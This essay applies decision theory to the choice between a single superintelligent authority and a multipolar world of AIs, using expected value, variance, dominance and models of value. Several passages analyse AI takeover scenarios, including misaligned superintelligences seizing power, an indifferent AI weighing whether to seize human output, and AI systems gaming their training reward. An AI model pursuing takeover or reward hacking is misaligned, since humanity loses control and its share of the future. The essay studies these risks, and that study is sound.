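# Risk Aversion, Worst-Case Rules and the Choice Between One Superintelligence and Many

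## The choice and how to compare uncertain futures

Advanced artificial intelligence may leave the world with one supreme authority, or with many powers, none of which can overrule the rest. A single authority with good aims could prevent wars and wasteful races and put the world's resources to excellent use, but one with bad aims could ruin everything, and nobody could stop it. A world of many powers seems more likely to turn out tolerably and less likely to turn out superbly. If that is right, and a single authority also does better on average, it is still an open question whether a rational person should prefer it, because its outcomes vary so widely.

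Such questions belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and values. Philosophers and economists built most of its tools for choices about money, but the tools apply just as well to choices between futures.

### Singletons and multipolar worlds

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

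This definition doesn't require a singleton to be good or to involve AI. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could each be one. Bostrom even counts a self-enforcing moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders, which gives outsiders a reason to join. A singleton may contain many kinds of people pursuing different goals, as a liberal state does. It may also do little beyond guaranteeing security and go almost unnoticed in daily life. In debates about AI, the singleton that matters most is a superintelligent system or whoever controls one, because a decisive technological lead is one of the more plausible ways for a singleton to form.

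All singletons have the ability to solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's main examples are arms races, a scramble for space that uses up the resources it is meant to win, a lone power that seizes a decisive technology and uses it against everyone else, and evolutionary pressures that lead a civilisation to a terrible outcome. The main drawback is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." When a single state stagnates today, its rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and better-run neighbours may give it a model for reform. None of these correctives would operate under a bad singleton. Bostrom adds two lesser drawbacks: some singletons would need extra bureaucracy, and trying to create one by force could itself be dangerous.

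The opposite term, "multipolar", comes from international relations, where scholars call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar according to whether it has one, two or more than two centres of power. An entry on the EA Forum (2021), the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, records a looser use of the word for any world with more than one such centre. The looser sense suits the question here. In a multipolar world, several AIs, states or groups hold lasting power and none can overrule the rest. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the same distinction for AI, between a future shaped by one superintelligence and a future shaped by several that cooperate and fight with one another.

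Similar terms appear in policy writing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) contrasts a "Monopoly" strategy, in which one project secures sole control of advanced AI, with a "Multipolar" strategy modelled on Cold War deterrence, nonproliferation and containment. "Monopoly" matches Bostrom's "singleton" only loosely, because a project with sole control of advanced AI would not yet be a singleton if nuclear-armed states could still threaten it.

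### An example with numbers

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. The table shows the two futures as prospects, each with one good outcome and one bad one. One unit stands for the good use of 1% of the resources that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach.

| | Singleton | Multipolar world |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 100 units (40% chance) | 30 units (90% chance) |
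| Bad outcome | 0 units (60% chance) | 0 units (10% chance) |
| Expected units | 40 | 27 |
| Standard deviation | 49 | 9 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. Zero stands for any future in which the resources produce nothing of value, whether because of extinction or because of an authority with worthless aims. The example leaves out futures worse than zero.

Expected value is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the singleton, that is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units, and for the multipolar world 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. The singleton in this example ends up with either 100 units or 0, so its expected value of 40 is not a forecast.

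An average can also hide features of a gamble that nearly everyone cares about. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes three bets, each worth about 4.5 on average. The first is a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin flip that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 5.5 million and otherwise loses 1. Someone who looks only at the average must be indifferent between the three.

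Variance is the usual measure of the difference. It is the probability-weighted average of each outcome's squared distance from the mean. The variance is 0.4 × 60² + 0.6 × 40² = 2,400 for the singleton and 0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 27² = 81 for the multipolar world. The square roots, about 49 and 9, are the standard deviations, which are easier to read because they are in the original units.

Variance is a crude guide to how frightening a prospect should be, because it counts good surprises as well as bad ones. The singleton's variance is 2,400, and 1,440 of that comes from the outcome in which things go wonderfully. The multipolar world's variance is much smaller, and nine-tenths of it comes from the failure. If a successful singleton delivered 200 units instead of 100, with every probability unchanged, the standard deviation would double to 98. That would be an improvement for anyone who likes more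 units, but a person who shunned variance for its own sake would count the change against the singleton.

### Stricter ways to compare risk

In *Increasing Risk*, the economists Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) looked for a better definition of what makes one prospect riskier than another with the same average. They considered three definitions. In the first, the riskier prospect is the safer one plus random noise. In the second, it is the safer one with probability moved from the middle towards both extremes without changing the average, which they called a mean-preserving spread. In the third, every risk-averse chooser prefers the safer prospect, where a risk-averse chooser is someone who gains less from each further unit than from the one before. They proved that these three definitions always agree, although the spread may have to be made in many small steps. Ranking prospects by variance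 can give a different answer.

A mean-preserving spread always raises the variance, but a higher variance does not prove that there has been a mean-preserving spread. *Stochastic Dominance* (2007), a set of Princeton University lecture notes, gives a counterexample. One lottery pays 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal chances, and another pays 0.1, 3 or 5.9 with equal chances. Both average 3, and the second has the higher variance, 5.6 against 5.0. A person who counts each unit up to 3 twice and each unit beyond 3 once is risk-averse, yet scores the second lottery higher, at 5.03 against 5.00, so the second is not a mean-preserving spread of the first.

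In the standard example, the singleton is not a mean-preserving spread of the multipolar world because their averages differ. It would be one if success in the multipolar world produced 44.4 units instead of 30, which would make both averages 40. Every risk-averse person would then choose the multipolar world. At 30 units, the multipolar world is still safer, but its average is 13 units lower, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is too much to give up for the added safety.

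Stochastic dominance extends the comparison to prospects whose averages differ. One prospect has first-order dominance over another if, for every level of success, it offers at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better one. Everyone who prefers more to less will then choose it, whatever they think about risk. Neither future dominates the other in this sense, because the multipolar world gives a 90% chance of at least 30 units against the singleton's 40%, but only the singleton gives any chance of at least 31 units, also 40%.

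Second-order dominance requires agreement only among people who prefer more to less and are not risk-seeking. A simple way to check it is to pick a ceiling, count any outcome above the ceiling as equal to it, and compare the averages. A prospect dominates if it does at least as well at every possible ceiling. With a ceiling of 30 units, the multipolar world scores 27 and the singleton 12. With a ceiling of 100, the scores are 27 and 40. The singleton scores higher once the ceiling exceeds 67.5 units, so again neither future dominates. The probabilities and payoffs alone do not settle the choice, even among cautious people, and any argument for one side needs a further premise about what the units are worth or how to treat risk.

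### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms prove

The best-known attempt to supply such a premise starts from conditions on preference that look hard to reject. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published it in 1944. They used four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the chooser prefers one or ranks them equally.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
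- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better after the same chance of the same third prospect replaces an equal part of each.

They proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if every outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the person always ranks prospects by expected utility. The preferences fix these numbers except for the choice of zero and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

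In the standard example, 0 units have a utility of 0 and 100 units have a utility of 1. The utility of 30 units is then the chance of 100 units, with nothing otherwise, that a person considers exactly as good as a sure 30. For someone who puts that chance at 30%, the multipolar world is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the singleton is worth 0.4, so they prefer the singleton. Someone more cautious might put it at 60%. The multipolar world is then worth 0.54 and the singleton is still worth 0.4, so they prefer the multipolar world. Both people obey every axiom. Someone who puts the chance at four-ninths, or about 44%, is indifferent between the two worlds.

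So the theorem requires a kind of consistency, but it does not imply that the singleton is better or that anyone must be neutral about risk in units. Each future in the example contains a 10% chance of nothing, and by independence that common part should make no difference. Without it, the choice is between a sure 30 units and a four-ninths chance of 100. A person who would take the sure 30 must also choose the multipolar world in the original example.

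The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defends transitivity with the standard argument that a trader could lead someone with cyclical preferences through a series of swaps, each of them welcome, that returned them to where they started with less money. Completeness is more doubtful for options as different as whole futures, since a person may have no view about which is better. Continuity seems wrong to many people when death is a possible outcome, because they deny that any chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10. But according to the entry, the same people would presumably accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill.

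The most famous objection is to independence, and the French economist Maurice Allais raised it in the early 1950s. In one version of his problem, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 with a 33% chance, $2,400 with a 66% chance, and nothing with a 1% chance. Many take the certain sum. A second problem replaces a 66% chance of $2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing in both options, leaving a choice between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many of the same people now choose the larger prize. Switching violates independence, and no assignment of utilities to the sums can account for both choices. Either many sensible people are making a mistake, or certainty has a value that expected utility theory leaves out.

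### Three sources of caution

Someone who prefers the multipolar world in the example might have any of three quite different reasons.

The simplest reason for caution is diminishing value. Perhaps the first 30 units of resources do most of the good that resources can do, and the next 70 add comparatively little. A person who believes this is cautious about gambling with units because they think the later ones are worth less. Expected utility theory can easily represent this with a concave utility function.

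People can also be risk averse because they give extra weight to bad outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses two coffee drinkers to distinguish this from diminishing value. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each of several cups as much as the last, but would need a very large upside before giving up a guaranteed minimum. Both prefer one sure cup to a coin flip between none and two. Expected utility theory has to explain both choices by saying that the second cup is worth less than the first, which is false for the second drinker. According to *Expected utility* (2002), Allais concluded that a proper theory needs separate measures of how much a person values outcomes under certainty and of their attitude to uncertainty. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a more recent rule of this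 kind, lets an outcome's weight depend partly on where it ranks from worst to best.

The remaining reason is distrust of the probabilities. A roulette wheel has known odds. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather statistics for the region, but she must still judge whether they apply today. There are no statistics for singletons, and the 40% figure is somebody's opinion. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a person who is averse to ambiguity as someone who minds a spread of outcomes only when the probabilities behind it are uncertain.

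Different arguments bear on each of these reasons for caution. Evidence that a civilisation could make good use of a hundredfold increase in resources should reduce the caution of someone who thinks extra resources have diminishing value. It should have little effect on someone who already values every unit equally but cares more about avoiding the worst outcomes. Better forecasting would reassure someone who distrusts the probabilities, unless it showed that the odds were bad.

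### Three meanings of "higher expected value"

The claim that a singleton has the higher expected value is ambiguous, and which meaning is intended can decide the argument. It may mean higher expected resources, which is true in the example (40 units against 27) but leaves open how much the units are worth. It may instead mean higher expected goodness, where goodness is how valuable an outcome is after accounting for any diminishing value of resources. Even if a singleton is better in this second sense, Allais and Buchak think it can be reasonable to give up some average goodness for a smaller chance of disaster.

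Or it may mean higher expected utility, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. These utilities are derived from a person's own preferences among gambles, so they already include whatever caution the person has. If the singleton has higher expected utility for someone who maximises it, that person already accepts the gamble. The cautious chooser from earlier, who needed a 60% chance of 100 units to match a sure 30, can consistently agree that the singleton has more expected units and deny that it has more expected utility. Risk aversion is always about a particular quantity, and this chooser is risk-averse about units but risk-neutral about utility.

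Philosophers disagree about how much the last two readings differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some take utility to measure something real, such as how desirable an outcome is, while others treat it as a convenient way of recording preferences. Anyone who holds both that utility measures goodness and that rational people maximise expected utility must reject risk aversion about goodness itself. This combined position is a substantial one in ethics, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not establish it. An argument that a rational person must prefer a singleton because it would command more resources on average needs this position or something like it, along with a premise about how goodness grows with resources.

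## Is a singleton really the riskier future with the higher average?

The standard example assumes that a singleton would do better on average (40 units against 27) and that its results would vary more. Both are empirical claims, and neither is obvious. The first has little room for error. If the multipolar world stays at 27 units, the singleton has the lower average once its chance of success falls from 40% to below 27%.

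### What rivalry costs

The usual reason to expect a better average outcome from a singleton is that it would have no rivals to fight or race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe three dangers in a race between great powers: a rival may get there first, the race may start a war, and the racers may neglect safety until humans lose control of the AI. War could come about because states short of time in a crisis hand nuclear decisions to AI. It could also come about because AI capability is harder to count than missiles, so each side might expect to win. And a state that sees a rival about to gain a decisive lead has a motive to strike first. The political scientist James Fearon is less worried, since he thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply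 that fear of a disarming strike can make states quick to launch even when the fear is unfounded.

A singleton may well come about through a race too, in which case its 40% chance of success must already include the danger of that race. A lasting multipolar world adds the prospect of further races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15% risk of catastrophe when a state races to superintelligence. If a multipolar world went through four separate races, each with that risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them would be only 0.85⁴, or about 52%.

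Their conclusion is more hopeful. They model two states that each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe brings both states a loss that can be much larger than 1. Both race if that loss is small enough, and both pause out of self-interest, without a treaty, if it is large enough. In between, either each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, or the leader pauses while the laggard gambles on overtaking it. So rivalry need not lead to racing, provided that leaders believe in the danger. Unfortunately, a balance of power keeps the two states nearly level, which is when the temptation to race is greatest.

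### What a single failure costs

One argument that a singleton has the lower average outcome is that its makers get only one attempt. If many AIs hold power, the makers of the second can learn from the faults of the first, and the other AIs can contain a rogue as long as defence is about as easy as attack.

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. With one superintelligence, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. With a large population of them, about 10% will almost certainly be friendly. They think humanity is more likely to survive in the second case, because it would have powerful advocates and could gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But they concede that a single superintelligence may be safer if persistent conflict among many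 is likely enough, because humans could die as bystanders.

Their verdict is tentative and concerns humanity's safety, so it does not show that the multipolar world has the higher average in units. A 10% chance that one friendly AI controls everything averages 10 units, and so does a certainty that friendly AIs control 10% of everything. The second is better on average only if humanity's survival is worth more than the share of resources that comes with it, or if a friendly minority can win over some of the rest.

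Failure under a singleton might also be only partial. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) models an AI that doesn't care about humans but wants what they produce. It can either seize everything now, worth S, and get only a little, s, in each later period, or take a moderate amount, T, in every period. It chooses restraint if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, where δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period relative to this one. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, it chooses restraint if δ is at least 0.5.

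Thompson derives this condition both for competing AIs and for a monopolist. With competing AIs, the AI's later loss comes from humans fleeing to a rival. With a monopolist, it comes from humans no longer bothering to produce. A patient AI spares humans in both cases, so competition matters most when the AI is impatient. Humans who can flee then lose heavily once, while those who can't flee keep losing. The argument requires that human work be worth something to a superintelligence. Even if it is, the outcome for a humanity that survives as a tax base might be much closer to 0 units than to 100.

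### The published estimates

Few people have put numbers on the two futures. The most direct attempt is a forum post, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*. It gives the leading AI project a 1/4 chance of avoiding existential catastrophe (the destruction or disempowerment of humanity) if it aims for a unipolar outcome, and a 3/4 chance if it aims for a multipolar one. It also puts the chance that the project aims for a unipolar outcome at 2/3, so its overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 58%.

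If the standard example uses these probabilities and keeps the same payoffs, the singleton averages 25 units and the multipolar world 22.5. The singleton still has the higher average, but its lead shrinks from 13 units to 2.5.

Very little supports the figures. The post's stated reasons are that projects seeking sole control would cut corners on safety and that sole control invites misuse. It offers no data, model or range of uncertainty. A commenter objected that the post seemed to assume AI would give some nation a decisive advantage before becoming a danger to everyone, and the author replied that an AI takeover was the most likely outcome.

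The post's categories also don't fit the question well. In one of its multipolar stories, the nuclear powers pool all frontier development in one closely inspected complex and build a single superintelligence that serves all their governments. That would probably be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. In another, one state wins outright and then gives its power away. The 3/4 is therefore partly an estimate of how much safer it is to build superintelligence openly and jointly than secretly and hastily.

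Other estimates do not separate the two futures. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, the philosopher Will MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be. His earlier estimate was below 1%. *Better Futures*, the series the essay belongs to, calls this expected value "Flourishing" and distinguishes it from "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. If 5–10% is right, both futures in the standard example are too optimistic, since even the multipolar world gets 30 units when it succeeds.

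### Spreading the risk

The claim that a singleton is riskier rests on diversification, the principle that makes a portfolio of many shares safer than a holding in one company. Suppose that n power-holders control equal shares of the resources and that each uses its share well with probability 0.4. On average 40 units go to good use, whatever n is. The variance of the fraction well used is

0.24 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

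The variance for a single holder is 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6), and ρ is the correlation between any two holders' results. ρ is 0 if they succeed or fail independently and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The formula comes from adding n variances of 0.24 and n(n − 1) covariances of 0.24ρ, then dividing by n² because the results are averaged. The table gives the standard deviation in units.

| Power-holders | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
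|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 10 | 15 | 21 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 16 | 35 |

Ten independent holders resemble the multipolar world of the standard example. They have an 83% chance of putting at least 30 units to good use, and only a 0.6% chance of wasting everything. But their average is 40 units, the same as the singleton's. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's terms, the singleton is a mean-preserving spread of the ten-holder world, so every risk-averse person should prefer the ten holders. The choice is hard in the example only because it assumes that a multipolar world also loses 13 of those 40 units, about a third, through conflict, waste or missed cooperation. It is not hard for anyone who thinks the losses from rivalry are much smaller.

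Correlation weakens the argument for many powers, because any number of them spreads risk no better than 1/ρ independent ones would. With ρ at 0.5, a thousand powers give no more protection than two independent ones. Suppose this correlation arises because there is a 50% chance that all ten powers have the same outcome and a 50% chance that their outcomes are independent. The chance that everything goes to waste is then 30%, compared with 0.6% if the outcomes were always independent.

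Powerful AIs could easily be correlated to this degree. Developers use similar methods, learn from much the same data and hire from the same pool of people. Rendall and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, a central training method, rewards an AI for what it does without revealing why it does it, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. If every developer relies on that method, a hidden flaw in one system is likely to exist in the others. Copying increases the correlation, because ten AIs descended from one stolen or published model are closer to one holder than to ten. Human rulers who all take advice from the same AI can be correlated too.

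### When one power can ruin everything

The diversification formula assumes that a bad power wastes only its own share. If it can destroy everyone else's as well, adding powers adds danger. Suppose each of ten powers independently has a 10% chance of ruining everything. The chance that the world survives all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, compared with 90% under a single ruler with the same chance of disaster. If survival is worth 100 units in both cases and ruin is worth nothing, going from one power to ten lowers the average from 90 units to 35 and raises the standard deviation from 30 to 48, so the singleton has both the higher average and the lower risk.

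For ten independent powers to match the 90% chance of success in the standard example, each could have no more than about a 1% chance of causing ruin. Correlation improves the odds: if all ten share one fate half the time, the world survives with probability 0.62 instead of 0.35. Shared training methods therefore make it more likely that all the powers fail together, but less likely that any of them fails.

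Having many superintelligences helps most where one good one can protect everybody. If each of ten has an independent 10% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 65%. Which calculation is closest to the truth depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence, and that may differ between cyberattacks, engineered diseases and nuclear weapons.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) considers the objection that decentralising AI multiplies the points of failure and makes oversight harder. It replies that distributed systems such as the internet, immune systems and ecosystems are known to be resilient, though it grants that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing. These examples are only partly reassuring. The internet survives the loss of a router because one router cannot bring down the rest of the network, but the worry is that one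 rogue superintelligence might be able to bring down the whole system it belongs to.

A power can also do great harm by making threats, without destroying anything. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals on a large scale unless Bob hands over resources. If he gives in, she spends them on things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, animals suffer in ways they would not have without the bargaining. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries a threat out.

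Even a few carried-out threats could do enough harm to outweigh a great deal of good. Suppose a unit of resources spent on carrying out threats does as much harm as ten units well used do good. Three such units would then cancel the whole 30 units of a successful multipolar world, and a fourth would make it worse than an empty universe. The standard example leaves out such results, so it makes the multipolar world look better than it is if threats are common. A singleton has no rival able to threaten it, though a cruel singleton could cause suffering for reasons of its own. Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth and doubts that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

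### Whether many powers would stay many

Diversification also lasts only as long as there are several powers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest in which the first advanced AI needs time to prepare an attack, and the second starts later and needs time to prepare a defence. The first ends up alone if its attack time is shorter than the second's lag and defence time combined. With an average lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, all in the same units, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%.

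In later versions of the model, the AIs weigh what they could gain and lose before they attack. Adding more AIs, or making each unsure whether it is ahead, favours defence. An attacker then has to beat every rival, and one of them may already be preparing to strike first.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues instead that once the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow until it is decisive. That may underrate politics, because a leader that could defeat any one rival may still lose to several together, and the rivals can see the danger coming. Diminishing returns to further research would also let them catch up.

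If the balance of power eventually fails, a multipolar world only delays a singleton. The singleton might then emerge through a war, with a ruler selected for its ability to win one. Even if the chance of collapse is only 1% each year, the balance has just a 37% chance of lasting a century.

### How many people should hold power?

So far a power-holder's chance of using resources well has been a fixed 40%. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* drops that assumption and asks how many people should share power to give the best chance of a near-best future. Its main model has three types of people:

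- Bodhisattvas have the right values and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds.
- Rivals want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as untouched space or copies of themselves.
- Easygoers would be content with a pleasant Milky Way and care little about what lies beyond it.

After AI has transformed the economy, an auction allocates the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies and leave the remote ones cheap. Bodhisattvas and rivals divide the remote galaxies, which hold nearly all the resources. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal means, the future has B/(R + B) of its possible value, or none if there are no bodhisattvas.

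Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. The chance that a group of N power-holders contains at least one person of either type is 1 − 0.9998ᴺ. When it does, bodhisattvas get half the remote resources on average, because the two types are equally common. The expected value is therefore 0.5 × (1 − 0.9998ᴺ). The table also gives the standard deviation under the same assumptions.

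| Power-holders | Expected share of possible value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 4% |

Contrary to the premise, a single ruler has by far the lowest average in the table, and also the lowest standard deviation because it fails almost every time. Adding holders raises the average and the standard deviation up to about 10,000 holders. Beyond that, the average can rise only slightly, and more holders mainly reduce the variance.

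The diversification formula is a special case of this model. If 40% of people are bodhisattvas, 60% are rivals and nobody is an easygoer, the average is 40% for any number of holders, and only the spread changes. Having many power-holders is so valuable in Forethought's version because good aims are rare and most other people are willing to sell the distant galaxies for little in return. If more than about 10% of power-holders are rivals, a few bodhisattvas no longer achieve much.

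A fourth type, the destroyer, brings back the problem of one power reducing the total value to zero, perhaps by starting a wasteful scramble for space or triggering a physical catastrophe that spreads across the universe. If destroyers are also 1 in 10,000, the best number of holders is about 5,500, with an expected value of only 19%. Forethought guesses that destroyers are between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, which puts the best number at about 10,000. It gives destroyers less weight than the other considerations because it doubts that one actor could do so much damage unopposed.

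Two further considerations favour spreading power more widely. First, a larger group can fund shared goods that each member values only a little. Suppose a unit spent on a shared good is worth to each person only a fraction m of a unit spent on their own favourite project. If everyone agrees to contribute, each person is better off once there are at least 1/m people, so a good worth a thousandth as much needs a thousand contributors. Second, people who share power can argue as equals. A lone ruler may hear only from flatterers, a problem that ten to a hundred independent power-holders would mostly solve. Larger numbers, up to about 10,000, make it more likely that someone will develop a rare but important moral idea and urge the others to adopt it.

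Forethought estimates that the best number of power-holders is 10,000 to 1 million, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. A small group that seized power would probably consist of colleagues with similar backgrounds, so it would count as far fewer people than it contained. The estimate is very sensitive to guesses with wide ranges, such as 1 in 4 to 1 in a million for the share of people who are bodhisattvas. It assumes that the right moral view values resources linearly. It also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it, both of which would favour spreading power more widely. For these reasons, Forethought's best guess is that the true optimum is above 1 million.

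### If slightly wrong values are worth almost nothing

The moral diversity model needs at least one power-holder with the right values, and nearly right values may not be enough. According to the value fragility claim, two slightly different sets of values can lead to completely different futures when very capable agents pursue them to the limit. If so, dividing the universe among ten superintelligences, each with values that are slightly wrong in a different way, might produce ten kinds of worthless result. The superintelligences might also negotiate a joint plan and carry it out as a single agent would, in which case their number would make no difference.

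Some people hope that competition would soften this, because agents that have to live alongside others cannot push their own aims to extremes. It is hard to see why that would make the outcome good by the standards of someone whose values no powerful agent shares, since a compromise between aims that person finds worthless can be worthless too.

Forethought's partial answer is that views that look opposed can sometimes share the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom could agree to create beings with plenty of both. But Forethought expects little gain from such bargains if two views value resources linearly and each has a very particular idea of their best use. It also thinks it unlikely that powerful people would all arrive at the right values after enough reflection. If they did, even a dictator might do well, and the number of power-holders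 would hardly matter. But if there are objective moral truths, people may find them too alien to act on, and if there are none, different people have no reason to reach the same values.

Fragility lowers the probability of a good outcome in both futures. If only 1 person in a trillion had values close enough to right, a world that shared power among eight billion people would have less than a 1% chance of including such a person. The singleton's 40% chance falls for the same reason. Fragility favours a singleton only if somebody can specify one set of values precisely and install it in the AI that wins, which would be especially difficult during a race.

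## Does value keep growing in step with resources?

In the standard example, the singleton leads the multipolar world by 40 units of resources to 27. Whether it also leads in value depends on how much the later units add. If value is linear in resources, twice the resources well used are worth twice as much at any scale, so the singleton still wins by 40 to 27. If value is concave, each further unit adds less than the one before, and the multipolar world can win.

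Suppose value is the square root of resources, so 100 units are worth 10 and 30 units are worth about 5.48. The singleton then scores 0.4 × 10 = 4.0, and the multipolar world scores 0.9 × 5.48 = 4.9. These scores are easier to read as certainty equivalents, the sure amounts of resources that are exactly as good as each gamble. The certainty equivalent is 16 units for the singleton, because √16 = 4.0, and about 24 units for the multipolar world.

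The square root belongs to a family of curves, xᵃ, which are linear when a is 1 and bend more as a falls towards 0. The two futures are equally good when 0.4 × 100ᵃ = 0.9 × 30ᵃ, which gives a = 0.67, and the multipolar world is better than the singleton for any lower a. At 0.67, doubling the resources still multiplies their value by about 1.6, so moderately diminishing returns are enough to favour the multipolar world.

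A bounded valuation also has a ceiling that no outcome can exceed. One example is x/(x + 30), which reaches half its ceiling at 30 units and three-quarters at 90.

| Valuation | Value of 30 units, as a share of the value of 100 | Certainty equivalent of the singleton | Certainty equivalent of the multipolar world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 30% | 40 | 27 |
| x to the power 0.67 | 44% | 26 | 26 |
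| Square root of x | 55% | 16 | 24 |
| Bounded: x/(x + 30) | 65% | 13 | 25 |

Across the rows, the multipolar world's figure hardly changes, while the singleton's falls by two-thirds. This follows from Jensen's inequality: on a concave curve, the average of the values is never more than the value of the average. On the square-root valuation, a sure 40 units would be worth 6.3, but the singleton, which averages 40 units, is worth only 4.0, because falling from 40 units to 0 loses 6.3 in value while rising from 40 to 100 gains only 3.7. This shortfall grows with the spread of outcomes, so the singleton's certainty equivalent is 24 units below its average, and the multipolar world's is less than 3 below.

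### Measuring a future against extinction

Which of these curves is right is an ethical question. *No Easy Eutopia*, an August 2025 Forethought essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, first defines what it means for one future to be twice as good as another. It calls a future "best feasible" if it is as good as the top 0.01% of the futures that humanity might reach. Extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. The value of any other future is the probability at which a gamble between a best feasible future, with that probability, and extinction otherwise is exactly as good as having that other future for certain. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, applied to how good futures are instead of to what one person prefers.

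A "mostly-great" future is worth more than 0.5 on this scale. If the best feasible result is 100 units, a successful multipolar world is worth 0.55 on the square-root valuation and 0.3 on the linear one, so it is mostly great only on the first.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if many likely futures come out close to the best, and fussy if few do. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live around the Sun, free, happy and at peace, with almost no suffering. Most people would not swap it for a 60% chance of something better and a 40% chance of extinction. Anyone who refuses must value the common-sense utopia at 0.6 or more, which is an easygoing judgement.

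The essay concludes that this judgement is probably mistaken, partly because a future can contain a serious flaw that its inhabitants don't notice. They might mistreat digital minds, for example, or hold the wrong theory of what makes a life go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the expected product is about 0.03.

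The product model explains how a pleasant future could be worth little, but it doesn't show that moral value works that way. If the factors can partly make up for one another, as health and friendship seem to in an ordinary life, one low score lowers the total value less.

### The case for linear value

The argument for a linear valuation rests on separability, the idea that each region of space and time adds to total value independently of the others. If a flourishing galaxy adds the same amount whatever happens elsewhere, a billion such galaxies are worth a billion times as much as one. Someone who denies this must say that the worth of a new flourishing galaxy depends on how many others exist, including galaxies that its inhabitants will never see or affect.

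Separability is a stronger assumption than it looks, however. Suppose two galaxies each have a 50% chance of flourishing, decided either by one coin flip for both or by a separate flip for each. Both arrangements produce one flourishing galaxy on average, so if each galaxy adds value independently of the other, they must be equally good. Many people would choose separate flips because they cut the chance of two lifeless galaxies from 50% to 25%. Spreading power among many holders is attractive for the same reason, so anyone who values diversification for its own sake has rejected this strong form of separability. They can still accept a weaker form, in which events in distant galaxies never change how we should rank options here.

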